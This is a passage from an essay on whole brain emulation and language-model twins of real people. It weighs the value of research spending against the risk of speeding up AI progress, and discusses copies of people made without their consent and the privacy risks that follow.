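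The memo also estimates the value of spending $100 million on emulation before general AI arrives. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10 percent chance that the world would pause AI development long enough to build them. If both happened, having emulations before the pause collapsed would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, but the spending would raise the chance of having them in time by only about 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points. The author calls the calculation very stylized. It doesn't apply to simulated users, which don't require a pause, and nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for them.

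### Faster AI progress

Brain research could also make AI more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that work toward a full emulation will first produce partial ones, and that AI developers can take the ideas that make those partial emulations intelligent. The research would then do harm until it succeeded completely, which is unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* also lists the risk that the technology could help people build less safe kinds of AI. Some companies are openly looking for such ideas. According to the essay, a startup called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

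Byrnes agrees that trying to build a full emulation would probably be harmful, but he wouldn't worry about a low-fidelity emulation that couldn't figure out anything new, since language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. By this standard, current methods seem fairly safe. Sensory digital twins don't learn after training, so they reveal little about how a brain learns, and brain-tuning has brought only small gains on other tasks. The memo's author also thinks neuroscience has contributed very little to recent AI, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make general AI arrive about a day sooner.

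The risk would grow if the methods improved enough for the ambitious uses. A copy that could do months of original research would have to learn as people do, and AI developers would want to know how it did so. Simulated users carry a more immediate risk. A developer can use them to test whether a chatbot manipulates people, but a scammer could also practice on them.

### Copies without consent

Unlike a whole brain emulation, a language-model twin can be made from someone's words alone, so anyone with a colleague's emails could make one without asking. Even a careful project can involve people who never agreed to it. Kiriluk couldn't agree to his twin, and his private messages came from conversations with other people. Many of the participants whose choices were used to train Centaur probably had no idea that their answers would later go into a language model.

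Better accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, because a twin that no longer attributed false opinions to someone could still reveal opinions that the person chose to keep private. Brain recordings make this privacy risk greater, since implants have already picked up inner speech that researchers hadn't asked for.

In the television series *Pantheon*, which Belkin discusses, companies exploit uploaded people as cheap labor, and some were uploaded by force. If ordinary AI is cheaper, companies have little reason to copy people for their labor, but someone might still want to copy a particular person. A campaign could test arguments on the twin of an undecided senator, and a thief could rehearse a phone call with a bank manager's twin until one approach worked.
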